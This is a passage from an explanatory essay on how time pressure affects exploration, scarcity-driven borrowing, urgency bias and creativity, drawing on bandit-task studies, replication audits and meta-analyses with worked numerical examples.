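The threshold exists because she gives up points once but may gain them on every later turn. On the first turn, she gives up a certain 6 points for an average of 2, a loss of 4. There is a one in five chance that she then gains 4 extra points on every later turn, which is 0.8 per turn on average, so she needs five later turns to break even. In terms of directed exploration, the untried option deserves a bonus of 0.8 points for each turn that will follow this one, which means no bonus on the last turn.

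With 20 turns left, she should try the option, even though four times out of five she will get nothing for that turn and go back to where she was. One such failure doesn't mean she chose badly. If trying is worthwhile at all, she should do it straight away, because each turn of delay lowers her expected total by 0.8.

Slow feedback raises the threshold. Suppose she has to stay with the untried option for three turns to find out whether it is good. If it is bad, she now misses out on 18 points instead of 6. Her expected total falls to 6.8n − 14.4, and trying the option is worthwhile only if more than 18 turns remain. In this example, the threshold is always six times the number of turns it takes to find out.

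### When nobody knows how many turns remain

People seldom know exactly how many chances they have left. Suppose that after each turn the game continues with probability c and otherwise ends for good. She is sure of the present turn, has a further turn with probability c, another with probability c², and so on. The expected number of turns is

1 + c + c² + … = 1/(1 − c).

In the example, never trying yields 6n over n turns, and trying yields 6.8n − 4.8. Because both totals are linear in n, she can find the expected totals by replacing n with the expected number of turns, which is 1/(1 − c), where c is the continuation probability. Trying is worthwhile if she expects more than 6 turns, which means that c must be above 5/6, or about 83%. If c is 80%, she can expect 5 turns, and trying yields 29.2 compared with 30 for never trying. If c is 90%, she can expect 10 turns, and trying yields 63.2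 compared with 60.

The same substitution works for other kinds of uncertainty about when the game ends, as long as her choices don't affect the timing. Using the expected number of turns can give a different answer from planning around the most likely case. If there is a 60% chance that the game lasts 2 turns and a 40% chance that it lasts 15, someone who plans for 2 turns will never try the new option. But the expected number of turns is 7.2, and trying the new option yields 44.16 on average, compared with 43.2 for never trying it. Most of the value of exploring comes from the long games, even though they are less likely.

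The reason to explore fades as a known last turn approaches. But if every turn has the same chance of being the last, someone who has played ten turns can still expect as many more as she could at the start, so the prospect of the end gives her no more reason to be cautious than it did then.

The calculation assumes that she cares only about her average total. If she needs 6 points on every turn to pay the rent, she may be right to avoid the untried option even with 20 turns left. The calculation also assumes that she knows the odds. People disagree about both the odds for research directions and the time left, so choosing a direction takes more than this calculation.

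### Whether people explore less when fewer choices remain

Wilson, Geana and colleagues devised the Horizon Task to test this, in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (2014). Each game has two slot machines, one of which pays more on average. In the first four turns, people have to play the machine the experimenter picks. They know whether one free choice or six will follow.

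People who choose freely learn most about the options they like. The four forced turns prevent this by controlling how often people see each machine. In some games, people must play one machine three times and the other once, so choosing the machine they have seen only once means picking the more informative option. In other games, they must play each machine twice, so neither is more informative, and the researchers attribute choosing the machine with the lower average so far to noise. The analysis uses only the first free choice, when people in short and long games have had the same chances to learn and differ only in how many choices remain.

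Wilson and colleagues found that people with six choices left were more likely to seek information and also chose more randomly, so both kinds of exploration seem to depend on how many choices remain. The increase in randomness is more surprising, because one might expect people to make mistakes at the same rate however many choices they have left. A little randomness early in a long game can be useful because it leads people to try options they might otherwise dismiss.

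Later experiments with the same task have found the same pattern. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* reports clear increases in both measures among 65 people, though Robert Wilson worked on this study too. It also tests whether choices that look random really are. People played each game twice, several minutes apart, with the same forced turns and the same payouts. Their two answers disagreed less often than they would have if people were choosing purely at random among close options. At least 14% of the variability that looks like random exploration was a consistent response to something about the game that the usual model misses and researchers haven't identified.

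Two other studies also suggest that directed and random exploration are distinct. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random*, inhibiting a region at the front of the brain with magnetic pulses reduced directed exploration but not random exploration. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* reports that directed exploration is linked to how steeply people discount later rewards, while random exploration is not. These findings make it more plausible that a time limit could reduce one kind of exploration while leaving the other unchanged or increasing it.

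The largest test of the horizon effect comes from another group. In *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity*, Dubois and Hauser (2022) tested 580 people online after publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan. Participants tried to pick the largest apples they could from three trees. They first saw up to three apples from each tree, and then had either one pick or six.

People chose the best tree they knew 52% of the time when they had only one pick, but 42% of the time on the first of six picks. With six picks, they more often started with a tree they had never seen an apple from (46%, up from 37%), and even chose trees that had looked poor slightly more often (5.0%, up from 3.9%). As in the calculation above, they got less at first and made up for it later. The first of the six apples was smaller on average than the single apple picked in the short games, but the average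 over all six was larger.

The effect has held up in other groups. *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth* reports that young people were more willing to pick less familiar trees when they had more picks left, with no sign that the effect differed between age groups. Adults behaved similarly in *Cortical Microstructural Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours*, which used the same game.

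On average, people explore less when fewer choices remain, and this result is much better established than the effect of a time limit. But Nussenbaum and Daw (2024), in *Individual differences in strategic exploration may reflect rational consideration of learning*, note that people differ a great deal in how much they consider the value of information. The evidence also shows that people adjust in the right direction, but not whether they adjust by the right amount.

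Participants in the laboratory can also see easily whether they have one choice or six, and they find out within seconds whether exploring helped. A person planning the next five years has to estimate how many more attempts she will get, and may be badly wrong. If she believes she has three attempts when she has twenty, she can explore too little even if her reasoning is sound.

### Telling the two causes apart

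Wu and colleagues imposed a time limit but kept the number of choices per round the same, so a shorter horizon can't explain why people explored less. The Horizon Task changed only the number of remaining choices. These two designs suggest that someone who has stopped exploring could test the reason by asking whether she would choose differently with more time to think but no more choices.

In the worked example, suppose she has 20 turns left but only a moment for each choice, and she keeps taking the known 6. If she had time to do the sum, she would see that trying the other option once would gain her 11.2 points on average, which she loses by rushing. Now suppose she has 3 turns left and all day to think. She takes the known 6 again, and more thought would only confirm that choice, because trying the other option would lose her 2.4 points on average. The chess players Anna and Boris differ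 in the same way, so if both stick to openings they know, only Anna is likely to be making a mistake.

Exploring less in a hurry can be the right choice, because thinking can use up turns too. Suppose she has to sit out a turn to work out whether to try the new option. Even if this always led her to the right answer, trying would then yield 6.8(n − 1) − 4.8, which is more than 6n only if n is above 14.5. With 10 turns left, she does better to keep taking the 6, although someone who already knew the answer would try the new option. In this range, the habit of repeating the last choice is a sensible way to save on thinking, of the kind Wu and colleagues describe. With more turns left, the gain from the new option is more likely to make up for the turn spent thinking.

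Real deadlines often shorten both the thinking time and the horizon, and the biologist with six months of funding faces both. She can easily test which one is keeping her from the new method by spending an afternoon on it, which would take less than one per cent of her remaining time. If she finds that the method takes five months to learn, she has good reason to stay with the old one. If she finds that she could have a first result in two weeks, then she had been too busy to look into the method, and the six-month limit was not the obstacle.

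## The scarcity mindset and the pull of urgent tasks

A biologist who is too busy to spend an afternoon on a new method saves a few hours now and may lose months later. Sendhil Mullainathan, Eldar Shafir and Anuj Shah think people who are short of money, time or anything else often make this kind of mistake. For example, poor people may take out loans at very high interest, and busy people may put off work that they then have to do in a greater hurry. The researchers think both happen because a shortage changes what people attend to.

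### From shortage to debt

Mullainathan and Shafir set out the theory in their 2013 book *Scarcity*. They define scarcity as having less than you feel you need, so a well-paid surgeon can be as short of time as a poor family is of money.

Suppose a researcher has four days left to write a grant application that needs six. The theory predicts what happens to her in steps:

1. The application takes over her attention, whether or not she wants it to.
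2. She uses her hours more carefully than she would in a quiet week.
3. She neglects other things, such as an email from a student whose experiment has gone wrong. The theory calls this combination of focus and neglect tunnelling.
4. She borrows from the future by promising a co-author comments next week. She underrates the cost because it lies outside the tunnel. Next week she is even shorter of time, so she borrows again.
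5. Worry about the application uses up memory and self-control, so she thinks less clearly about everything else too.

The first and third steps resemble Easterbrook's idea that aroused people use fewer cues. The borrowing step is new, and so is the claim that different kinds of shortage work in the same way. Each step needs its own evidence, because people can concentrate without neglecting anything important, and can borrow for other reasons.

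### Borrowing time in a quiz

In 2012, Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir published five experiments in which people played games with either a small or a large budget. The experimenters assigned people to be "poor" or "rich", so differences in education or upbringing can't easily explain the results. The same researchers describe the games in *An exercise in self-replication* (2019) and report what happened when they repeated them with far more people.

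In one game, players fired blueberries at waffles with a slingshot. Poor players had 3 shots per round and rich players had 15. The poor players took longer to aim and earned more points per shot, as the theory predicts.

In three of the games, time was the scarce resource. Players guessed popular answers to survey questions, as in the television quiz *Family Feud*, with a small or large budget of seconds. Some had to move on when their time for a round ran out. Others could keep guessing, but the extra seconds came out of their overall budget, sometimes with interest.

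An invented example shows how borrowing can lower a player's score. Suppose she has 300 seconds, enough for 20 rounds of 15 seconds. She earns 60 points in the first 15 seconds of a round, when the obvious answers come to mind, and only 10 more if she continues for another 5 seconds. If she never borrows, she earns 1,200 points. If she borrows 5 seconds every round without interest, she plays only 15 rounds and earns 1,050. If each borrowed second takes two from her budget, she plays only 12 rounds and earns 840.

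Time-poor players' scores followed the same order. In the replication, their scores averaged 0.48 when players could not borrow, −0.02 when they could borrow without interest and −0.41 when they could borrow with interest, on a scale where one unit is about a standard deviation. Time-rich players scored about the same in all three conditions.

Time-poor players also borrowed more, 29% of their budget compared with 8% for the time-rich. This difference is less informative, because the same few seconds are a larger share of a small budget, and players with little time have more occasions to borrow because they run out more often. The drop in their scores is better evidence of a mistake, since they could have refused to borrow and would probably have done better.

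Another version tracked how debts built up. Time-poor players went into debt faster than time-rich ones. In the replication, the option to borrow lowered time-poor players' scores by 0.78 and time-rich players' scores by 0.31, so a shortage of time seems to worsen a mistake that people make anyway.

### Which results held up

Shah and colleagues registered their methods in advance and repeated all 13 of the original analyses. The original experiments had between 56 and 143 participants each, and the replications had between 876 and 1,439. Nine analyses gave the same result, two found a much weaker effect in the same direction, and two failed to replicate. The table shows one or two results for each claim.

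| Claim | Measure | 2012 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage improves use of the resource | Points per shot, poor and rich | 2.31 and 1.67 | 2.42 and 1.91 |
| Shortage leads to more borrowing | Share of time budget borrowed, poor and rich | 22% and 8% | 29% and 8% |
| Borrowing at interest hurts the poor | Score without borrowing and with it | 0.60 and −0.48 | 0.48 and −0.41 |
| The poor neglect useful information | How much previews helped the rich (they did not help the poor) | 0.67 | 0.15, not significant |
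| Focus on the present leads to borrowing | Correlation between aiming time and shots borrowed | 0.34 | −0.01 |
| Shortage tires the mind | Score on a later test of mental control, poor and rich | 45.1 and 52.9 | 44.1 and 42.0 |

The result on fatigue came from a 2012 experiment with a word-guessing game, in which "poor" players got fewer guesses than "rich" players and afterwards did worse on a test of mental control. Camerer and colleagues (2018) failed to reproduce this in a project that repeated social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. They tested the fatigue claim because they repeated the first experiment in each paper, although Shah and colleagues say the claim was not central to theirs. *Some Consequences of Having Too Little*, an entry in FORRT's online catalogue of replications, lists this attempt as failed and the 2019 replications as mixed.

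In 2019, poor players did slightly better than rich players on the test. Shah and colleagues suggest that the rich players may have been more tired because they had made more guesses and completed more puzzles. If so, the game was a bad test of whether shortage itself is tiring, and the 2012 result never gave much support to the claim that it is.

The evidence for neglect is also weak. In one experiment, some players saw previews of later questions, which could help them decide how to spend their time. In the original 2012 study, only rich players benefited, which seemed to show that poor players were too absorbed in the current round to use the previews. In the replication, the previews hardly helped anyone. Players who concentrated harder on their shots also didn't go on to borrow more. Poor players focus more and borrow too much, but there is little evidence that the focus causes the borrowing.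 If it doesn't, reminding people of next week's work may not stop them from borrowing time from it.

Zhao and Tomm tested neglect more directly by tracking people's eyes as they chose from a menu with a small or large budget, in an experiment described in *Financial scarcity and cognitive performance* (De Almeida, Scott and colleagues, 2024). Those with less money looked more at prices and paid less attention to a discount that would have been especially useful to them. In further experiments by Zhao and Tomm, people who were short of time were more likely to miss cues that would have saved them time and to forget earlier instructions. These results support tunnelling, but the work is not entirely independent, because Zhao has also published with Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir.

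### An audit of later studies

Many other researchers have built on the 2012 paper. In *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) tested how well a sample of this work replicates. They searched 198 articles that cited the 2012 paper for scarcity studies they could repeat online. They repeated 20, each with 2.5 times the original number of participants, and registered their methods and analyses in advance.

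Only four of the 20 replications produced a significant result. In three of them, people thought about a financial constraint and then made a financial or consumer choice. The fourth repeated a study that linked economic insecurity to physical pain. In the results as first published, 80% of the replications found a smaller effect than the original study, and 30% found an effect in the opposite direction.

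The original studies were probably too small. O'Donnell and colleagues estimated how likely each one was to detect an effect of the size they found. For 11 of the 20, even the upper end of the estimate was below one in three. When most studies in a field have such poor odds but nearly all report success, researchers have probably left many failures unpublished, or tried several analyses and kept the best.

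A year later, *Correction for O'Donnell et al., Empirical audit and review* (O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues, 2022) fixed several errors. The 2021 article had described all 20 original results as significant, but two had been null, including one from Camerer and colleagues' replication project. The team also withdrew one unsuccessful replication because its materials differed from the original study's, and ran it again. Excluding that study, four of the 17 originally significant effects replicated. New analyses of two studies by Shah's group barely changed the estimates.

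The audit doesn't contradict the finding on borrowing, because it did not repeat the borrowing games. It sampled later studies, many of which made people feel short of something by asking them to recall a time when they had too little, or by showing them pictures. A few minutes of this may not make someone think like a person who has been short of money for years. The audit could not test real hardship, and O'Donnell and colleagues note that some of the largest effects come from field studies in hard-to-reach communities. Shah and three colleagues also replied that the audit had mischaracterised the literature.

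O'Donnell and colleagues advise researchers to build on the findings about financial constraints and financial choices, and to avoid relying on the rest. This advice seems sensible for studies that only remind people of scarcity, but it is discouraging for the question of research directions, because the better-supported effects concern shopping and saving.

### Money and mental capacity

The best-known study of real hardship tested Indian sugarcane farmers before the harvest, when they were short of money, and again afterwards. *The Impact of Financial Resources on Cognitive Performance* (Szecsi, Kolumban and colleagues, 2025) compares the effect of this shortage to that of losing a night's sleep. But farmers also work hard and may sleep badly before a harvest, and by the second round they had already practised the tests.

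Two recent meta-analyses on money and thinking have quite different results. De Almeida and colleagues combined 256 results from 29 datasets, covering nearly 112,000 people. On average, people with less money scored 0.43 standard deviations lower on cognitive tests, or about 6 points on an IQ scale. Once they took education into account, the gap fell to 0.15, or about 2 points.

Much of this evidence compares richer people with poorer ones, so it can't show how much of the difference between them is caused by poverty. Poverty can disrupt schooling, and people who find schoolwork difficult may earn less later. Adjusting for education doesn't fully solve the problem, because it also removes from the estimate any harm that poverty does through schooling.

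Szecsi and colleagues included only studies in which people's real financial resources changed before the test, through a cash gift, a payday or a harvest. Across 26 results from 14 studies of about 30,000 people, those with more money scored 0.06 standard deviations higher (95% interval 0.00 to 0.18), or about one IQ point. The data were only 1.35 times as likely if money has an effect as if it has none (the Bayes factor), which is almost no evidence either way.

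The answer also depended on the kind of study. Cash gifts gave moderate evidence of a small benefit (a Bayes factor of about 8), while comparisons around payday gave moderate evidence against one (0.18). But when Szecsi and colleagues varied their methods, only 3 of 12 analyses of cash gifts supported a benefit. They also found moderate evidence against an effect on memory, including working memory, though this result also depended on the analysis. It counts somewhat against the theory, which holds that worry about money takes up working memory.

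### Choosing the task that expires first

People may also favour an urgent task when they have plenty of time. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, Yang and Hsee, 2018) reports five experiments in which people tended to choose a less rewarding task because it would expire sooner. Unlike the effects described by scarcity theory, this one does not require a shortage of anything, and people could easily finish either task in the time allowed.

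The Press Herald, a newspaper in Maine, describes the first experiment, in which 124 participants chose between a task that earned three chocolates and one that earned five. The three-chocolate task could be available for only 10 minutes, while the five-chocolate task was available for 24 hours. *Mere Urgency Effect*, from the marketing newsletter Why We Buy, reports that 13.3% of the control group chose the smaller reward. More people chose it when it came with a short time window. Urgency can't explain all of the bad choices, since some people made them without it.

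Doing the task that expires first is often sensible. If a person has time for both tasks, she should start with the one that expires first, which earns her three chocolates, and then do the other, which earns her eight. If she starts with the eight-chocolate task, the other may expire before she gets to it. She may also reasonably prefer a task that is easier, or a reward that is more certain or comes sooner.

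Zhu and colleagues designed their experiments to rule out these reasons. If she can do only one of two equally hard tasks, the longer window is no disadvantage. The task that earns five chocolates has a larger reward and gives her more time. Economists say it dominates the other task, meaning it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Someone who still chooses the task that earns three chocolates seems to be responding to the time window itself.

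*People tend to choose impractical and ineffective approaches to tasks and deadlines* (Ercolano, 2018), a press release from Zhu's university, reports that the effect was stronger among people who generally felt busy and weaker when the experimenters reminded people of the payoffs at the moment of choice. Both findings fit the idea that people think about how long a task will be available and lose sight of what it is worth.

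The five experiments come from one group, and no other group seems to have replicated them. A University of Waterloo thesis, *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance*, found a different mistake in a game where participants ordered tasks with different deadlines and point values to earn as many points as possible. Participants who planned the order in advance did nearly as well as they could have, but the others gave too much weight to importance, not urgency.

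For example, suppose a form is worth 4 points and is due in two days, while a report is worth 10 and is due in four. Each takes two days. Someone who starts with the form can finish both and earn 14 points, but someone who starts with the report earns only 10. The Waterloo players could often do several tasks, so the order mattered more than it did for Zhu's participants. People may therefore neglect urgency when they plan a sequence and overrate it when they make a single choice, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

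There is a little evidence from professional researchers. Sangers's blog post *Urgency, not importance, decides what gets done* describes a diary study of 29 research and development engineers. Urgent tasks were more likely to get finished. Importance on its own made no difference, and after accounting for urgency, more important tasks were slightly less likely to get done. This fits the mere urgency effect, but it may also be because important tasks take longer. An engineer who spends most of her week on a difficult design and an hour on an urgent form could finish only the form, even though she put the design first.

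Distant deadlines can cause problems too. Ercolano describes other experiments, by Zhu and different co-authors, in which people planned a party or their retirement. With a later deadline, they judged the task harder and committed more time and money to it, even when the date had nothing to do with its difficulty. The researchers argue that this can lead people to procrastinate or give up. The effect was weaker when the task was well defined or people had experience with it. A new research direction is seldom well defined, so giving someone a year to explore it could make it look more daunting than giving her a month.

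### From money and quizzes to a shortage of time

The finding on borrowing is the easiest to apply to a shortage of time, because many of the players were short of time. A researcher borrows time when she skips a control experiment to meet a submission date and then has to redo the work. She can also borrow it from exploration, by finishing an old paper in the afternoon she had set aside for a new method. That afternoon is easy to give up because nobody is waiting for its results. But the games last minutes, and nobody has shown that researchers do this over months.

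Players also had to repay borrowed seconds within the same game, whereas outside the laboratory some borrowed time never has to be repaid. Suppose borrowing a day now means losing two later, and a later day is worth as much as one today if it counts at all. Borrowing is then worthwhile if the chance that the later days will count is below 50%. A researcher who thinks her work will probably be obsolete in five years can reasonably borrow from the sixth year. This reasoning doesn't justify borrowing from next month. If there is a 95% chance that next month's work will count, she gives up 1.9 days on average to gain one.

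A researcher who expects to try only two more research directions has a short horizon, but she may still have every afternoon free. The games are not evidence that she will tunnel or borrow too much.

The research on money and mental capacity is much harder to apply to time. Poverty can bring pain, bad sleep and disrupted schooling that a busy scientist may not face. She can also often drop a commitment, while a poor family can't just stop paying rent. The effect of money on thinking is itself small and uncertain, so we have little basis for claiming that a shortage of time makes researchers think less clearly about everything else.

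The mere urgency effect may, for example, lead a researcher to work on a review due tomorrow instead of reading about a new direction. The effect depends on one task expiring sooner than another, so a belief that time is short for everything would not by itself favour the review. That belief could still make people feel busier, and the effect was stronger among busy people. Reminding people of the payoffs weakened the effect in one experiment, but there the experimenters knew what each task paid. A researcher can remind herself why the new direction might matter, but she has to guess how much it is worth.

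## Creative performance under time limits in the laboratory

In the experiments on bandits, gambles and quizzes, people chose from options they were given. Researchers also have to think of the options, and time pressure may affect that differently. Psychologists have studied this by varying the time people have for divergent-thinking tests, such as listing uses for a brick.

### What more time changes

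Said-Metwaly and colleagues combined 57 results from 12 studies of time limits published between 1971 and 2015. If a study tried several limits, the analysis used only the shortest and the longest. On average, people with more time scored 0.81 standard deviations higher (95% interval 0.24 to 1.38). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with more time scored higher than about 79% of the people with less time.

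| Measure | Average gain from more time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.89 | 0.32 to 1.47 |
| Fluency | 1.02 | −0.58 to 2.63 |
| Flexibility | 0.74 | −1.04 to 2.52 |

Only the gain in originality is statistically significant, but the three gains in the table are similar in size, and the one for fluency is the largest. The estimates for fluency and flexibility are much less certain because they come from fewer results and, for fluency, the results disagree more. The table therefore doesn't show that extra time makes ideas rarer without making them more numerous or varied.

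The overall figure of 0.81 is probably too high. The largest gains, of more than three standard deviations, all come from a single study of German ninth-graders. A test for missing studies also suggested that the overall and fluency averages were inflated, though it found no sign of this for originality. The ten American studies had an average gain of only 0.55. A second meta-analysis, *Is more time better for divergent thinking?* (Paek, Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues, 2021), found a gain of 0.67 across 237 results from 22 studies. A gain of half to two thirds of a standard deviation therefore seems a safer estimate. Even this relies on modest evidence, since Said-Metwaly and colleagues rated seven of their 12 studies as weak and none as strong.

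Six of the 12 studies measured originality, five of them by how rare the answers were. None of the six divided the score by the number of answers, so people with more time may have scored higher partly because they wrote more.

The sixth study, an online experiment Hass published in 2015, largely avoids this problem because raters scored only a fixed number of each person's best answers. Without a time limit, the 73 students gave fewer answers on three of the four fluency measures, but their best answers were more original, by 0.35, 0.03 and 0.54 standard deviations on the three originality measures. So more time may improve the ideas themselves, but by less than the average of 0.89.

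One study in the meta-analysis used a task closer to real work. In 2014, Tsenn and colleagues gave 39 undergraduates either more or less time to come up with design concepts. Students with more time produced more concepts (a gain of 1.07) and more varied ones (0.62), but their concepts were hardly more novel (0.00 and 0.08 on two measures). With so few students, the data are still consistent with a gain in novelty of up to about 0.6, so the study is weak evidence against a benefit to novelty. It is still a reason to be careful about extending the brick results to engineering.

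Lengthening the time limit helped more than removing it. In Said-Metwaly and colleagues' analysis, people with a long fixed period gave many more answers than people with a short one (a gain of 2.25), while people with no limit gave hardly any more (0.10). Paek and colleagues found the same tendency in a larger set of studies, with a gain of 0.90 in studies that compared different amounts of time and 0.49 in studies that compared a limit with no limit.

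A likely explanation is that people with no time limit stop once ideas become hard to find, while people with ten minutes to fill keep going because they have nothing else to do. However, the figure of 2.25 comes from only two studies, one of them the German study with the extreme results.

### Why later ideas are rarer

People's later answers to an open question tend to be more original than their earlier ones. Psychologists call this the serial order effect. Beaty and Silvia (2012) tried to explain it in *Why do ideas get more creative across time?*. According to Said-Metwaly and colleagues' summary of the results, people produced ideas fastest in the first few minutes and then slowed sharply, while originality kept rising.

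Suppose someone lists uses for a brick for five minutes. She thinks of the common uses first, and each later idea is more likely to be one that few other people mention. A shorter time limit could therefore cut off her more unusual ideas.

| Minute | New ideas | Chance that each is rare | Rare ideas expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 10% | 0.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 20% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 30% | 0.3 |
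| 5 | 1 | 30% | 0.3 |

If she has to stop after two minutes, she has 9 ideas and can expect 0.6 of them to be rare. After five minutes, she has 13 ideas and can expect 1.6 rare ones. The extra three minutes increase her total by less than half but nearly triple the expected number of rare ideas. By the fourth minute she is still finding rare ideas as fast as she did at the start, though she may feel that she is getting nowhere because she has only one idea a minute instead of six.

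In this example, the shorter limit lowers originality only by ending her list early. She doesn't feel hurried or think any differently. This makes the meta-analyses harder to interpret, because a time limit could lower originality by cutting people off, by making them anxious, or both. A study could separate the two effects by telling some people they have two minutes and others they have ten, then comparing only the answers from the first two minutes. If the ten-minute group's early answers were more original, the time limit would be changing how people think.

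The serial order effect has two main explanations. In the first, ideas spread by association. "Brick" brings to mind walls, walls bring to mind houses, and after a while the person reaches something remote without doing much except waiting. In the second, the person searches deliberately, rejecting the obvious answers and looking for new categories.

The evidence mostly favours the second explanation. Beaty and Silvia found that the serial order effect was smaller among more intelligent people. This makes sense if they are better at skipping obvious answers, so their first ideas are already fairly original. It is harder to explain if people only have to wait for associations to spread.

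*Neural correlates of serial order effect in verbal divergent thinking* (2017) came to a similar view by recording brain activity early and late in the task. One brain rhythm was stronger early than late among people who were worse at suppressing unwanted responses, but didn't change among those who were better at it. The study suggests that people come up with more original ideas by suppressing obvious ones and switching to new categories, though a change in a brain rhythm is indirect evidence of how people come up with ideas.

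People may need less time to find rare answers if they can deliberately skip obvious ones. In a separate analysis of 38 studies, Said-Metwaly and colleagues found that explicitly asking for creative or unusual answers raised originality by 0.83 standard deviations, about as much as allowing more time did. It had almost no average effect on the number of answers.

A time limit may make it harder for people to follow a request to be creative. Asking for creative answers raised originality by 1.84 standard deviations when people had no limit, but by only 0.49 when they had one, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. I would not rely much on this difference, because the largest gains without a limit, from 2.7 to 9.7 standard deviations, came from two studies of school pupils, and effects of that size are hard to believe.

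### Stress, evaluation and control

Time limits can also be stressful. The review *The Creative Brain Under Stress* explains that the body and brain respond to stress by putting vigilance and survival first. This may leave less capacity for creative thinking, and experiments have found that stress makes people worse at switching between tasks. But some forms of stress do no harm.

Byron, Khazanchi and Nazarian (2010), in *The Relationship Between Stressors and Creativity*, combined 76 experiments covering 82 separate samples of people. They found that two features of a stressful situation affect creativity. The first is evaluation, the chance that other people will judge a person badly. People who faced mild evaluation were more creative than people who faced none, while people who faced strong evaluation were less creative. The second is control, how far people believe their actions can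 affect the outcome. The less control people felt they had, the less creative they were, with no sign that a small loss of control helped.

These findings concern evaluation and control rather than time pressure itself, and time limits vary in how much of each they involve. Suppose a student has five minutes to write down ideas that nobody else will read. She faces little evaluation and, if five minutes is enough, has a good deal of control. Another student has five minutes for a task that needs twenty, while an examiner watches. She faces strong evaluation and can do little to avoid failing. The 2010 results suggest that the second student's creativity will suffer more, even though both have the same time limit.

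Control over the outcome also differs from control over the deadline. A scientist who can't move a deadline may still believe that her work this month will affect what happens when it arrives. Another may have chosen her own deadline and then realised that she can't meet it whatever she does. The second scientist has less control by the definition in *The Creative Brain Under Stress*.

Fifteen years later, Huang and Yu (2025), in *The double-edged sword of stress*, repeated the analysis with newer studies and looked at time pressure more directly. Across all kinds of stress, creativity fell by an average of 0.20 standard deviations. Evaluation and competition together had almost no overall effect (−0.08, not significant), while non-social stressors, including time pressure and physical stress, lowered creativity by 0.45. An effect of that size means that the average person under non-social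 stress does worse than about two thirds of people who are not under stress.

The figure of −0.45 covers other kinds of stress as well as time pressure. Huang and Yu also compared age groups and found that adults' creativity suffered most under time pressure and was fairly stable under other kinds of stress. Children's creativity suffered more from competition, physical stress and difficult tasks. The result for adults is more relevant to scientists.

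The two analyses agree that strong evaluation reduces creativity. They agree less about mild evaluation, which clearly helped in 2010 but in 2025 produced only a small gain that could be due to chance. Both fit a curve in which a little evaluation is harmless or slightly helpful and a lot is harmful. The existence of the harm seems more secure than the existence of the benefit. (The agreement is also less impressive than it looks if, as seems likely, the two analyses share many of the same experiments.)

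Competition makes these results harder to apply to research. Huang and Yu found that adults and adolescents seemed to be more creative when they competed. Scientists are often short of time because they have rivals, so a race could help their creativity through competition and hurt it through time pressure. The averages don't show which effect is larger when both occur.

It is also unclear how much of the harm from time pressure is due to stress. If an experimenter creates pressure by shortening the task, even people who stay calm lose their later, rarer ideas, and that loss then counts as an effect of stress. This may be one reason why time pressure looks worse for adults than the other stressors, many of which don't reduce thinking time.

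### Breaks and incubation

A tight limit can also leave no time to put a problem aside and come back to it, a break psychologists call incubation. In a typical experiment, everyone works on a problem for the same total time, but one group stops partway through to do something else. If that group does better, extra working time can't be the reason.

*Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) combined 117 studies of taking a break from a problem and found an average benefit of about 0.32 standard deviations. The benefit was about 0.65 for divergent-thinking tasks and smaller for insight puzzles. A later analysis, *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), found a benefit of 0.39 across 195 results from 52 studies. So the average benefit has held up, although it is modest. At 0.39, the average person who takes a break does better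 than about 65% of those who don't.

A break may help because people forget a wrong approach. Someone who has been trying the same formula on Luchins's water jars may forget it on a walk and then see the shorter solution. The break may also help because she comes across something that suggests an answer, or just because she was tired.

Sio and Ormerod found that breaks helped more when people had worked on the problem for longer beforehand. A short time limit could therefore leave too little time for a break and too little work before it to make it worthwhile. They also found that breaks helped less when people spent them on a mentally demanding task. A scientist who switches from one hard problem to another may benefit less than one who does a routine task, such as washing glassware.

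These experiments don't show that someone facing a deadline should take a break, because the people who take one usually get as much working time as those who don't. Someone with 40 minutes to solve a problem who takes a 10-minute break has only 30 minutes left to work. A test of whether the break is worthwhile would have to compare 30 minutes of work and a 10-minute break with 40 minutes of work. The benefit of incubation could be real but too small to make up for the lost time.

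This problem mostly disappears over longer periods. A scientist with six months left goes home every evening, and she can set a hard problem aside to work on something else. She loses these breaks only if she responds to the deadline by working every evening and weekend.

### From minutes to months

The main objection to applying these findings to research is that the experiments are too short and artificial. Most of the people in the time-limit studies were students with no special knowledge of bricks or reason to care about them. They also had to produce their ideas from memory, whereas a scientist can run an experiment, get a result that makes no sense, and have an idea she could not have had beforehand. Such ideas depend on months of work, so a ten-minute test can't show how cutting time affects them.

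The studies also provide little evidence about time limits of days, let alone years. Said-Metwaly and colleagues left out a 1969 study in which some people took the test home, because it differed too much from the rest. Pressure lasts much longer at work, where *The effect of time pressure on individual work outcomes* (Yuan, Wu and Xie, 2024) found almost no average relationship between time pressure and innovation (a correlation of 0.03 across 44 samples). *The nonlinear effect of time pressure on innovation performance* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2023) found that high pressure went with more innovation. Workplace studies are worse at separating cause from effect, but their results make it hard to assume that the laboratory figures carry over to a job.

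The best reply is that some important parts of research take only an hour or so. Before a scientist commits to a direction, she has to think of several, and she may do this in a single meeting. Her task is then quite like the brick task. The first directions she thinks of will probably be the ones that anyone in her field would mention. If the meeting ends there, she won't consider the rarer ones, even if she then spends two years working carefully on the best of the obvious ones.

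This reply applies only to listing options. It doesn't show that a scientist's ideas will be less original if a project has to be finished in two years rather than four. It also assumes that experts, like students, think of the obvious ideas first. That seems likely, since experts have obvious ideas too, but an expert's first idea may be better than a student's tenth.

If the reply is right, the harm takes little time to prevent. Paek and colleagues found that extra time helps less as people get more of it, so a scientist doesn't need a month to list research directions. She could spend an hour on the list, try to think of unusual directions, and spend another hour on it a few days later. If she stops after ten minutes, she probably feels more hurried than she is, or thinks she has run out of ideas when she has only run out of obvious ones.

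## Time pressure and creativity at work

Employees can be short of time for months on projects that matter to them, unlike most participants in laboratory experiments. Researchers have examined in dozens of studies whether employees under more time pressure are more or less creative, and the results conflict.

### A diary study of 177 employees

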